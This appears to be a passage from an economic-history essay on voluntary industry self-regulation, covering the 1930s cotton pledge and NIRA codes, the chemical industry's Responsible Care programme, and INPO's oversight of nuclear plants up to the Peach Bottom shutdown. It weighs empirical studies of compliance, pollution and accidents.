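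Events in Georgia give this suspicion some support. In 1931 the state legislature considered a bill to ban night work by women and minors in manufacturing, and Storrs records that two representatives of the cotton manufacturers opposed it at a hearing. The bill covered all manufacturing and its ban began at 7 p.m., so they may have had other objections. Still, their opposition fits the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in which firms volunteer something to avoid a law that would demand more.

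### Who signed and what the mills did

In December 1930, the Wanganui Chronicle reported that the Institute was trying to get definite agreement from 75% of the industry. It is unclear whether the Institute succeeded. Best, in the official account, says only that "a majority of the mill managements" agreed. *Today in women's history*, an item on the left-wing news site People's World, says that more than 80% of the industry complied. That figure may be right, but the official account doesn't confirm it, and a mill could sign without complying.

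Massachusetts law already barred women from textile mills after 6 p.m., so a mill there gave up nothing by signing. No southern state had a similar ban. The southern mills that ran at night had the most to lose, and the Institute was targeting them, although it avoided emphasising this in public. If they refused, it was most likely because a second shift was their main advantage over northern mills.

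In April 1931 an organiser named Casey looked for mills near Atlanta that had taken women off the night shift and found none. She worked for the National Woman's Party, which opposed labour restrictions that applied only to women and saw the plan as a way to push them out of their jobs. Her report is an impression from one area, and she was looking for women who had lost work, not auditing payrolls.

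Best's survey used payrolls from 132 South Carolina mills, in most cases for a week in January or February 1932. About three in four of the mills (98) ran night shifts, which employed 13,141 people, of whom 1,926 (about 15%) were women. Dunn and Hardy had earlier estimated that 60% of the state's mills ran at night and that women and minors made up 35% to 40% of the night workers. The figures are not strictly comparable, partly because Best's count doesn't separate boys from men, but they suggest that many mills took women off the night shift and kept running it with men.

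If so, much of the industry kept its promise but got little of what it wanted. The historian Louis Galambos implies this, reasoning that many men in the Depression would work for women's wages. Storrs is more cautious, noting that nobody really knows how far men took over women's jobs at night or what the mills paid them.

The limit on hours may have fared worse than the ban. In 66 of the South Carolina mills the night shift lasted 11 hours, so five full nights would have totaled 55 hours, over the agreed limit of 50. The 55-hour limit on the day shift added no legal requirement for these mills, because it was already state law. Dunn and Hardy say nobody tried to enforce that law, and mills commonly had employees work extra minutes before the shift and at lunch.

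Every mill that refused made the pledge more expensive for the others. A mill that closed at night still had to pay for the same buildings and machines but had less cloth to sell, while a neighbour that stayed open could charge less. It is hard to say how much business the mills that complied lost this way, since prices and demand were falling for everyone. The Institute's next actions suggest that its members wanted the holdouts brought under control.

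### The first code

In the spring of 1933 the Institute's directors backed a 40-hour week for workers and an 80-hour weekly limit on running a mill. Time magazine reported that George Sloan, the Institute's head, had secured only 10 million of the industry's 30 million spindles for the plan and intended to ask President Roosevelt for support once he had 20 million. That was a much smaller share than the majority of mills that had agreed in 1930, but Sloan was now asking for far more. Roosevelt had recently said on the radio that 90% of the industry was good-hearted, but even a good-hearted owner would have struggled to compete on a 40-hour week with a rival who ran 55.

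Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act on 16 June 1933. The act suspended the antitrust laws and had each industry write a "code of fair competition", which became law once the president signed it. In exchange for higher wages and shorter hours, the government let industries restrict competition. Many politicians and businessmen believed that higher wages would increase spending and so revive the economy.

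The cotton code came first, on 9 July, and adopted both the 40-hour week and the 80-hour limit. *Wages in Cotton-Goods Manufacturing* (Hinrichs, 1938), a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, treats the change in the South as a cut in weekly hours from 54 to 40. Hourly pay had to rise by 35% to keep weekly pay the same.

With the antitrust laws suspended, the industry could limit the machines directly, whoever tended them, and no longer needed to pursue its aim by restricting women's night work. Associations of thread makers, yarn merchants and finishers asked to come under the cotton code, and in November 1933 the National Recovery Administration (1933), the agency that ran the codes, reported on the proposal.

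The Institute had also gained a great deal of power. Sloan chaired the committee that administered the code while remaining the Institute's spokesman, and neither workers nor consumers had a seat on it. According to the North Carolina History Project's *Textile Strike of 1934*, wages rose at first, but a later cut in the work week from 40 hours to 30 reduced weekly pay by 25%. The mills' control over the code was a greater danger to workers than violations of it. Workers joined the textile union in huge numbers and struck across the country in September 1934.

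Other industries followed cotton, and the government eventually approved 765 industry and supplementary codes. Some of their terms had little to do with treating workers decently. The steel code prohibited new blast furnaces, and the ice code stopped firms from luring away one another's employees. More than 700 applications arrived in the first six weeks, too many for officials to check every clause.

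### Fines, jail and the Blue Eagle

A firm that broke its code faced a fine of up to $500, its owner faced up to six months in jail, and every day of violation counted as a separate offence. Local boards also told firms to pay workers their withheld wages. A small firm had reason to worry about the fine, because $500 would pay for 1,250 hours of labour at the usual minimum wage of 40 cents an hour.

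Hugh Johnson, who ran the National Recovery Administration, disliked going to court and relied on pressure from customers instead. Firms that complied could display the Blue Eagle, a patriotic emblem with the slogan "We Do Our Part". Shoppers signed a pledge to buy from these firms and received a lapel pin. Johnson said that losing the emblem would be "a sentence of economic death".

Most industries could not write a code quickly, so in July 1933 the government offered individual firms a temporary "blanket" agreement on wages and hours. Cotton never came under it because its own code was already ready. A firm that accepted the blanket terms got the Blue Eagle at once, and Johnson claimed that 96% of commercial and industrial firms had signed either a code or the blanket agreement by November. Taylor's *Buy Now! Buy Here!* reports that post offices ran out of posters and that shopkeepers with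 no employees, whom the law did not cover, begged for an emblem because they feared a boycott.

The Administration took much longer to set up a way to withdraw the emblem. It created its Compliance Division only in October 1933, with 54 offices and about 1,400 staff. When an officer received a complaint, he first visited the firm and tried persuasion. If that failed, the local director invited the owner in for a talk. Only officials in Washington could impose a penalty. After a closed hearing, they asked the offender to sign a promise to comply, and if he still refused, they sent a telegram ordering him to hand his Blue Eagle to the postmaster. Fines and jail required a referral to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, and then a court. The first telegram went to a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana, on 11 October, nearly three months after the emblem appeared.

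Henry Ford, the best-known holdout, refused to sign the automobile code, although his company's wages and hours were already better than the code required. Historians think he objected to opening his books and to the workers' right to unionise. Newspapers attacked him, and several state governments announced they would stop buying his cars. Chevrolet and Chrysler ran advertisements boasting that they had signed. Ford still kept his market share, and federal agencies were quietly buying from him by the autumn of 1934.

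Taylor doesn't think this proves the emblem was useless from the start. Shoppers could use it to judge firms they knew nothing about, whereas Ford's wages were already well known. Ford was what Lenox calls a loner, so his example shows little about what would have happened to a famous firm that refused to sign and paid badly.

### Why firms stopped complying in 1934

By the spring of 1934 firms across many industries were breaking their codes. Taylor and Klein (2008), in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, asked why this happened when the penalties were the same as in 1933. Their model starts from a firm that decides whether to comply. It does so as long as

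θ₁BE + θ₂F ≥ (π_d − π*) + γ

The left side is what the firm expects to lose by cheating. BE is the business it would lose along with its Blue Eagle, F is the loss it attaches to a fine or jail, and each θ is the probability it assigns to one of these punishments. The right side is what it gains by cheating. The term π_d − π* is the extra profit from breaking the cartel's rules while the other firms keep them, and γ is the cost of complying, mainly the higher wages, which it avoids. Unlike in the ten-firm example, part of the penalty comes from customers. If they care enough about the Blue Eagle, a small fine can be enough.

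The θs are beliefs, and they can be wrong. Suppose each firm in an industry would gain 100 by cheating and lose 1,000 if punished. It then cheats when it thinks the odds of punishment are below 10%. In the first months, most firms guess 30% or more, but a few guess 5%, cheat, and go unpunished. Firms that had guessed 15% now lower their estimate to 8% and cheat as well, and firms with higher estimates see two groups go unpunished. Compliance can collapse this way without any change in the law or in how often officials enforce it.

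The codes also gave firms a reason not to discipline one another. In an ordinary cartel, members can answer a price cut by cutting their own prices. Under a code, that would have been a violation, and the firm that retaliated could have lost its Blue Eagle. Taylor and Klein add that while the boycott worked, firms that complied could profit when a rival defected. If one of ten firms lost its emblem and customers worth 90, and those customers divided evenly among the other nine firms, each would gain 10. Once shoppers stopped caring about the emblem, that gain disappeared and only the government could punish violators. Private punishment might not have achieved much anyway, since studies of earlier bromine and sugar cartels found that members seldom retaliated hard.

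The record of complaints over the life of the Act shows how rarely the government stepped in.

| What happened to complaints | Number | Share of all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Received by local offices | 155,102 | 100% |
| Judged valid and settled locally by persuasion or threats | 88,872 | 57% |
| Referred to Washington | 7,136 | 4.6% |
| Passed on to the Litigation Division | 2,064 | 1.3% |
| Reached a court | 564 | 0.4% |

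Taylor and Klein infer that the actual odds of punishment were low throughout and that only firms' beliefs about them changed. The totals don't show how the odds changed from month to month. But there was no compliance division before October 1933, so enforcement can hardly have been stricter at the beginning, when compliance was best.

Taylor and Klein measured what firms believed about the Blue Eagle emblem by checking the first 25 advertisements in each of eight newspapers every Thursday from August 1933 to June 1935. The emblem appeared in as many as 44% of them in September and October 1933, about 22% by January 1934 and around 5% from January 1935. Some firms still had the right to use it but removed it from advertisements they otherwise left unchanged. This is fairly strong evidence that they no longer thought it brought in customers.

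They then compared this measure with monthly output in 66 industries and hourly wages in 30 of them from 1927 to 1937. Lower output suggests that a cartel is working, and higher wages suggest that firms are obeying the labour terms. When the emblem was common in advertisements, output growth was lower and wage growth higher. At the peak of 44%, their estimates imply that being under a code reduced monthly output growth by about 4 percentage points and raised wage growth by about 1 point. At 5%, both effects were small and had reversed. Complaints about breaches of trade rules peaked in April and May 1934 and tended to be high when the emblem was scarce, with a correlation of −0.61.

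Taylor and Klein acknowledge that the emblem may have lost its value because the cartels were already falling apart, and they had too few months of data to test which came first. Their results pool all the industries, so they do not show whether cotton mills behaved like the rest.

Accounts from the time fit the story about beliefs rather well. The head of the lumber code wrote that most firms obeyed for many months because they feared punishment. Then a few cheated openly, nobody stopped them, and they encouraged their neighbours to do the same. In December 1933 the compliance board in Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned because Washington had done nothing about the violators it reported. The board estimated that 30% of local firms were complying, although nearly all of them displayed the Blue Eagle, so by then shoppers could learn very little about a firm from the emblem.

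The Administration looked for an inexpensive way to make firms fear punishment again. In February 1934 the wife of Pennsylvania's governor complained that sweatshops were displaying Blue Eagles, and the next day the Administration called for the emblems' removal from 12 large firms. Its chief lawyer also drew up a plan to make examples of well-known violators. A few cases made headlines, but by then local offices were receiving thousands of complaints a month.

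### Rival explanations

The economist Barbara Alexander emphasises differences in cost between firms. Firms that could produce much more cheaply than others had more to gain by undercutting the code price. In the macaroni industry, which she studied closely, the head of the code begged officials throughout 1934 to prosecute large violators, while departments of the Administration gave conflicting opinions on whether the rules were legal. Matthew Krepps found that profit margins rose more under codes that made firms file their prices openly, a rule that was relatively easy to enforce. These findings help explain why firms kept to the codes better in some industries than in others. They explain the timing less well, because the differences in cost already existed when firms were complying in 1933.

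Other explanations fit the timing better. Recovery was slow, and by early 1934 shoppers who had paid extra for patriotic reasons had seen little benefit. Employers may also have stopped believing that higher wages would bring back their customers. For some firms the code was too expensive. In November 1933, 17 of the 20 restaurants in Chambersburg, Pennsylvania, gave up their Blue Eagles together, saying the rules would ruin them. A boycott was no threat to them because almost every restaurant in town had quit. In May 1934 a government review board said the codes helped monopolies at the expense of small business. That probably hastened the decline, but the share of advertisements with the emblem had already halved by January.

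Taylor and Klein think Alexander's and Krepps's work complements theirs, which seems right. A firm with lower costs gains more from cheating, so a small fall in the expected penalty is enough to make it cheat.

Doubts about the law's constitutionality also weakened it well before the Supreme Court ruled. The Administration's lawyers were slow to prosecute because they feared losing, and they tried to choose friendly judges. In constitutional challenges that reached the district courts, 80% of Democratic judges ruled for the Administration and 71% of Republican judges ruled against it. When government lawyers are afraid to test a law in court, firms have less reason to comply than the written penalties suggest.

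### The Schechter judgment and what followed

The decisive case concerned the Schechter brothers, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn and had been convicted of breaking the live poultry code, including its rules on wages and hours. On 27 May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. It held that Congress had given away its power to make laws, because the Act let the president approve almost any code an industry proposed without setting a real standard for approval. It also held that the brothers' business was local, so Congress could not regulate their wages and hours under its power over trade between states.

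The ruling annulled the cotton code along with the rest because the objection to the president's power applied to every code, even though a cotton mill that shipped cloth across the country was less obviously local than a Brooklyn slaughterhouse. It removed both the fines and the exemption from antitrust law. Mills could still keep to the old terms individually, but they again risked prosecution if they agreed to restrict output and punished those that didn't comply.

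In many industries the price and output rules had largely stopped working a year before the Court's ruling, so the ruling changed less than the number of codes suggests. Taylor (2019), in *Deconstructing the Monolith*, stresses how much the Act's effects differed between industries and over time. The labour terms lasted longer than the cartel rules. In manufacturing as a whole, the average working week lengthened in 1936 as the economy recovered, but hourly pay did not fall back to its early 1933 level.

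Cotton mills kept part of the code in practice. Hourly wages stayed well above their level before July 1933, and the 55-hour week did not return as the standard, although some mills cut wages between April 1937 and August 1938. The limit on machine hours did not last. By 1938 Hinrichs was discussing the third shift as part of the industry's capacity, and three 40-hour shifts make 120 hours a week, 50% more than the code had allowed. American mills used 2,755 million pounds of cotton in 1935 and 3,656 million in 1937, more than in any earlier year in his figures, which begin before the First World War. Much of that increase must have come from the recovery, but the agreement was originally meant to stop mills from meeting every rise in demand by running through the night.

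The wage terms survived because breaking them was risky for mills, not because of goodwill. A mill that added a night shift could sell more cloth, but one that cut wages to their old level risked a strike by workers who had already walked out in 1934. Congress gave unions new legal protection in July 1935, and employers had reason to expect another law on wages and hours. That law, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, set minimum wages directly instead of asking industries to write their own codes. Textiles, which had received the first code in 1933, fell under the new law's Industry Committee No. 1.

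## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and its years without penalties

Half a century after the cotton mills asked the government to make their agreement binding, American chemical companies wrote the Responsible Care code, partly because they hoped to avoid new laws. For its first fifteen years, the code did not require members to undergo independent audits.

### Why the industry acted together

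In December 1984, a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King put the number of deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000. The disaster also hurt companies that had no connection to the plant. Insurers became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, and small spills in the United States became national news. A vice president of Dow Chemical later recalled realising that his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from someone else's accident.

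The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry was already falling, from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, had about 180 members that produced most of the industry's output. In October 1989 they ratified Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It consisted of ten general principles and six codes, which covered emergencies and relations with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the safety of products after sale. The codes contained more than 100 management practices, which called for companies to carry out certain tasks and employ certain specialists but left each company to set its own targets. The association wrote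 in one publication that companies "move at the pace that's right for them".

Each member graded its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by 2000, when King and Lenox published their study. Competition law limited the penalties it could use, so it relied on embarrassment. At regional meetings, chief executives of leading firms pressed companies that were making slow progress, and the association offered those companies help. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The nuclear industry's association, by contrast, could pass its findings on a bad plant to a federal regulator.

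Outsiders had little chance of spotting a member that ignored the codes. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a 1992 test in which the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about their policies. The programme required companies to make these policies public, but only about 19 plants answered all nine questions.

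### Which companies joined

King and Lenox used the federal database of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The database gives the weight of each chemical released, but a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. They therefore weighted 246 chemicals, counting a chemical more heavily if a smaller accidental release of it required emergency action. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

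A large plant will usually emit more than a small one, and a maker of synthetic fibres more than a maker of industrial gases. King and Lenox allowed for this by estimating what a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit in each sector and year. They scored each plant on the difference:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant with a score above zero was dirty for its size and sector. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

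The sample contained 130 participating firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, which owned about a third of the plants. Firms with more at stake in the industry's reputation were more likely to join, as Olson's theory would predict. These firms were larger, concentrated more on chemicals and had better-known names, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which companies they recognised. But firms that polluted more than others of their size and sector were also more likely to join, as were firms in dirtier sectors.

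Adverse selection predicts this, but it doesn't show that dirty firms joined to hide. Companies with poor controls also have the most to learn from their peers, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully. The programme also didn't unravel, as it might have if its reputation had kept worsening. King and Lenox found no sign up to 1996 that dirty firms were rushing in or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

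### Whether members reduced pollution faster

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990, by 0.045 points a year on the relative score. The score's standard deviation, which measures how widely firms differed, was 0.8, so over six years the shortfall would add up to about a third of a standard deviation.

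King and Lenox then tried to control for permanent differences between firms by measuring how each firm's rate of improvement changed when it joined or left the programme. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left, so the test relied on little data. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it had not made them improve faster than other firms.

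More surprisingly, King and Lenox found that non-members' annual rate of improvement in total emissions was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than before, while members' was only about 2 points higher. They suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, joining relieved companies of some of the pressure that was making non-members clean up.

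In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought King and Lenox's study had not solved the problem of self-selection, which could have made the programme look either better or worse than it was. They also distrusted the figures on changes in output that the study had used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

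They addressed this with an instrumental variable, which is something that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, bringing its Louisiana plant into the programme too. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise change what the Louisiana plant emits, so any resulting change there can be credited to the programme. This reasoning fails if the New Jersey plant develops a cleaner process and the Louisiana plant copies it. For firms with only one plant, they used other predictors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the programme existed.

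Their final estimates covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution 15.9% above what it would otherwise have been. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

The result depends on how the researchers adjusted the data. In an earlier draft with a smaller sample, they reported that air pollution per employee had fallen by 11.8% a year among participants in the 1990s and by only 2.6% among other plants. Some adjustment is necessary because participants started out dirtier, and King and Lenox had found that dirty firms tend to improve faster whether or not they are members. But the estimated increase also changed between versions. In the draft, the researchers found no average effect in most calculations and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few.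 The two teams' work is good evidence that the programme did not reduce members' pollution, but weaker evidence that it increased it.

### The accident study

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. They examined 1,867 firms with 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Companies had to report such accidents to the federal workplace-safety agency.

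Participating plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. Companies with hazardous plants may have been more likely to join, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again needed an instrumental variable. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of "hazardous air pollutants", for which federal law required plants to install strict controls. A firm that emitted a lot of these pollutants had to pay for the controls anyway, so it could join the programme for the good publicity and meet the pollution code at little extra cost.

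The share should affect accidents only through its effect on whether firms join the programme. An incinerator that destroys fumes before they leave a plant does not stop a worker from falling or a tank from bursting. If firms with a high share joined more often and had fewer accidents than otherwise similar firms, the programme is the likely reason for the lower number of accidents.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated one equation for whether a firm joined Responsible Care and another for whether a plant had an accident. They allowed unmeasured characteristics, such as an especially dangerous process, to affect both. They also controlled for plant size, past safety inspections and fines, and union membership. The table shows the accident rates their model implies for participating plants, per 100 plants a year.

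| Accidents | Without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Related to the codes or to process safety | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The study's main result is a reduction of 2.99, or 69.3%. This reduction and the one in accidents related to the codes or to process safety are significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold. The estimate for fatal accidents is not significant.

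The size of the effect is hard to believe. Accidents related to the codes or to process safety are a subset of all accidents, yet the model's estimate without the programme is 6.70 for this subset and only 4.31 for all accidents. The model also implies that without the programme, participants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-participants actually had. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead compared participating plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. However, this method can only match plants on characteristics that the researchers could measure.

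There is also some doubt about the instrument. If firms that had to install pollution controls modernised their plants at the same time, the method would attribute the resulting safety gains to the programme. The link between hazardous air pollutants and joining also differs between studies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) found, in an appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, that firms with a higher share of these pollutants were less likely to participate. Their data covered later years and their model included other variables, so this doesn't refute the original finding. But either result is easy to explain. A firm that has just paid for expensive controls may join because the programme costs it little more, or stay out because it has already spent enough.

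### Why accidents might fall when pollution did not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the safety and pollution results differed because of what each improvement cost. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and discuss it with peers may start asking why a faulty valve has not been fixed. Fixing it is fairly cheap, workers want a safe plant for their own sake, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict some of the chemicals in the database, so a company might gain little by emitting less.

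This fits the theory of voluntary agreements, since a precaution that pays for itself needs no penalty. But non-members should then have wanted it too. The explanation works only if managers were overlooking safety measures that would have saved money, and the programme drew their attention to them. If so, members' advantage should shrink as other companies discover the same measures or the law forces them to catch up. The federal government introduced a process-safety rule in 1992. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to 1995–2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up. However, their sample contained only 150 accidents, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

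Accident records are also more reliable than pollution records, because a company can hardly hide a death but calculates its own emissions. If joining the programme led a company to measure its releases more carefully, its recorded pollution would rise even if its actual pollution did not. That could explain the apparent increase in pollution, but not the fall in accidents.

Members may also have cared more about one another's explosions than about routine emissions, because an explosion at one company makes the news and harms them all. This explanation is plausible for a programme that began after the Bhopal disaster, but the studies don't test it directly.

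Finally, the difference may come from the methods. The pollution and accident studies used different instruments, and each study mainly measures the programme's effect on firms whose decision to join depended on its instrument. That effect could have differed between the two groups of firms. If the fall in accidents was real, cost seems the best explanation. A modest improvement in safety during the 1990s is plausible, but the evidence for a 69% reduction is one fragile estimate.

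### How the programme protected the industry's reputation

Barnett and King asked whether the programme achieved its founders' aim of stopping one company's accident from harming the others. They searched news reports from 1980 to 2000 for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries. From 359 possible cases, they kept 92 that had injured or killed someone and did not coincide with other major news about the company. They measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved from their expected level over the five days after each accident.

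Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, and after the programme began it was negligible.

The improvement came mainly because accidents at member companies now did less harm to other companies' share prices. But members' shares were no better protected than non-members'. Companies outside the programme therefore benefited from the better reputation without adopting the codes, the kind of free riding that the ten-firm example predicts.

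These results concern how much each accident harmed other companies, not how many accidents occurred. Investors may have worried less because members were safer, or because the industry had become better at reassuring people. Barnett and King favour an explanation based on information. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and one city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. The association spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved a centre that connected emergency crews with chemical experts, but none of these activities required a company to reduce its emissions.

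Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain their result by adding the time since the disaster to their model, and found that it had no significant effect. But they compared periods in a single industry, and other changes in the 1990s could have reassured investors.

King and Lenox point out that reputation differs from the shared resources that communities have often managed well. Fishermen who overfish will run out of fish whatever they tell the public, but a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of pollution instead of reducing it. After reading confidential association documents, the researcher Michael Givel argued that the programme was a publicity effort to hold off regulation, according to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's summary of his work.

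### The move to outside certification

In 1996 the association introduced reviews in which people from other companies examined a member's management at its headquarters and plants. These were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. When the Public Interest Research Group repeated its telephone test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information the programme required.

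In June 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. Members had to obtain it from 2005, complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. According to Li and colleagues, the association had recognised by 2002 that the law had caught up with the programme's requirements. The programme was also losing outside support, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from it.

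Academic research probably played a smaller part. King and Lenox concluded in 2000 that a code like this might need well-informed outsiders with the power to impose penalties. But by then the programme was already moving towards outside verification, and industry leaders had publicly called its results disappointing. The study may have strengthened the case for certification, but there is no good evidence that it prompted the change.

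Requiring certification had no discernible effect on pollution on average, according to *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019). The study compared emissions at participating and other plants before and after the requirement, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. An unpublished 2013 version had apparently found a reduction, but the published result held up under several different methods.

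Li and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for accidents. They found no significant effect in either their 2014 draft or the published version, which used data on 1,136 plants. In the draft's sample, participating plants had no accidents in 2004 or 2009, so a real improvement would have been hard to detect.

The auditors certified a company's management practices, not its emissions or accident rate, which may be part of the reason. A company could presumably pass with sound procedures and undemanding targets. An audit is also not a penalty in itself.

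Certification might have worked by driving the worst companies out of the association, but the accident study could not detect this effect. Li and colleagues had membership lists for 2001 and 2005, but the association refused to provide the ones in between. They assumed that any firm missing from the 2005 list had left, and dropped its plants from the data after 2001. Companies that quit to avoid an audit would therefore not appear in the comparison.

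## American nuclear operators and self-regulation backed by a regulator

American nuclear utilities formed a safety association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979. They let its inspectors into their plants and accepted its grades, whereas chemical companies graded their own progress under Responsible Care for years. INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant. It is therefore a poor test of whether voluntary agreements hold without enforcement, although it is often cited as proof that an industry can regulate itself.

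### Why one accident threatened every utility

In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) estimate in *Learning by Accident?* that the plant losses, clean-up and litigation cost billions of dollars. A presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards as well as follow stricter federal ones. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and by the end of 1980 every utility that operated or was building a nuclear plant had joined.

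The Three Mile Island accident involved only one company, but the NRC responded with more inspections, more detailed reporting and a plan to improve control rooms and training across the industry. Utilities with clean records had to pay for these too. The Price-Anderson Act, which limits what operators owe after an accident, also linked the utilities financially. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the liability cover the act required at about $660 million. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, argues that the act made the plants one another's insurers and that the utilities understood this only after the accident.

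*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the best-known account of what followed. Before the accident, Rees writes, each utility behaved like an "independent barony". Afterwards, executives came to see badly run utilities as a threat from within the industry. Rees calls the system they built "communitarian regulation", in which members hold one another to a shared idea of professional conduct. INPO's standards set out the responsibilities of each job, and its inspectors avoid checklists.

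Rees's argument explains why the utilities wanted an association, but not why theirs was so much stricter than the chemical industry's. Chemical companies were also hostages of one another after Bhopal, so the difference lies more in how INPO worked.

### How INPO put pressure on a plant

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) considered INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. As of 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data in advance, then spent two weeks on site examining maintenance and engineering and watching operators work in a simulator. INPO matched the industry's salaries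 so that its inspectors would know as much as the people they inspected.

INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, between 40% and 50% got a 2, and most of the rest got a 3 or 4. INPO gave its assessment to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers. If the inspectors learned something useful to other plants, INPO circulated the lesson without naming the site.

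Once a year, INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose plant had a grade of 4 had to explain it immediately. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a grade of 1 and mentioned no others. Jim von Suskil, who oversaw nuclear operations at NRG Energy, told Claims Journal (2010) that executives with poor plants "are really challenged by their peers". Chemical executives had also pressed laggards at meetings, but they relied only on each company's own report.

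The grades also affected insurance. Utilities insured their plants against damage, decontamination costs and power interruptions through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by its customers. NEIL could read the grades at INPO's office, and it charged sites with top grades lower premiums. A utility that left INPO had to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would arrange equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left, but the oil spill commission thought that if one did, NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling its cover.

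A firm can leave most trade associations with little consequence, but a utility that left INPO risked losing its insurance. The owners of a mutual insurer also have good reason to carry out a threat to withdraw coverage, since they pay for a careless member's losses.

INPO met with the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. A utility that ignored its peers could soon face an agency with the power to shut down its plants.

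INPO had less authority at first. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged it during its first five years, and it emerged stronger from a review by senior executives.

### What it took to change Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest case was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, run by Philadelphia Electric. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the case in a letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf. Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had given ample warning, but the company accepted that its own response had been inadequate.

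INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5. The oil spill commission says a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running. INPO sent letters and a follow-up team, and Pate went to Philadelphia to see the chief executive. After the next inspection, in October 1986, the grade improved to 4. The insurer's influence had not been enough either, since NEIL had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's evaluations of the company's plants. Mild pressure from the regulator also failed. The NRC imposed a $200,000 penalty in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November.

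In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to join the shifts and improve the operators' conduct. The engineers reported problems to managers without result, then told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency received the information on 24 March 1987 and ordered the shutdown on 31 March. People the company later interviewed described operators playing video games and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

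*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but Pate's letter doesn't support this. He wrote that the engineers "blew the whistle", and his summary of INPO's earlier inspections mentions low standards and bad attitudes but not sleeping operators.
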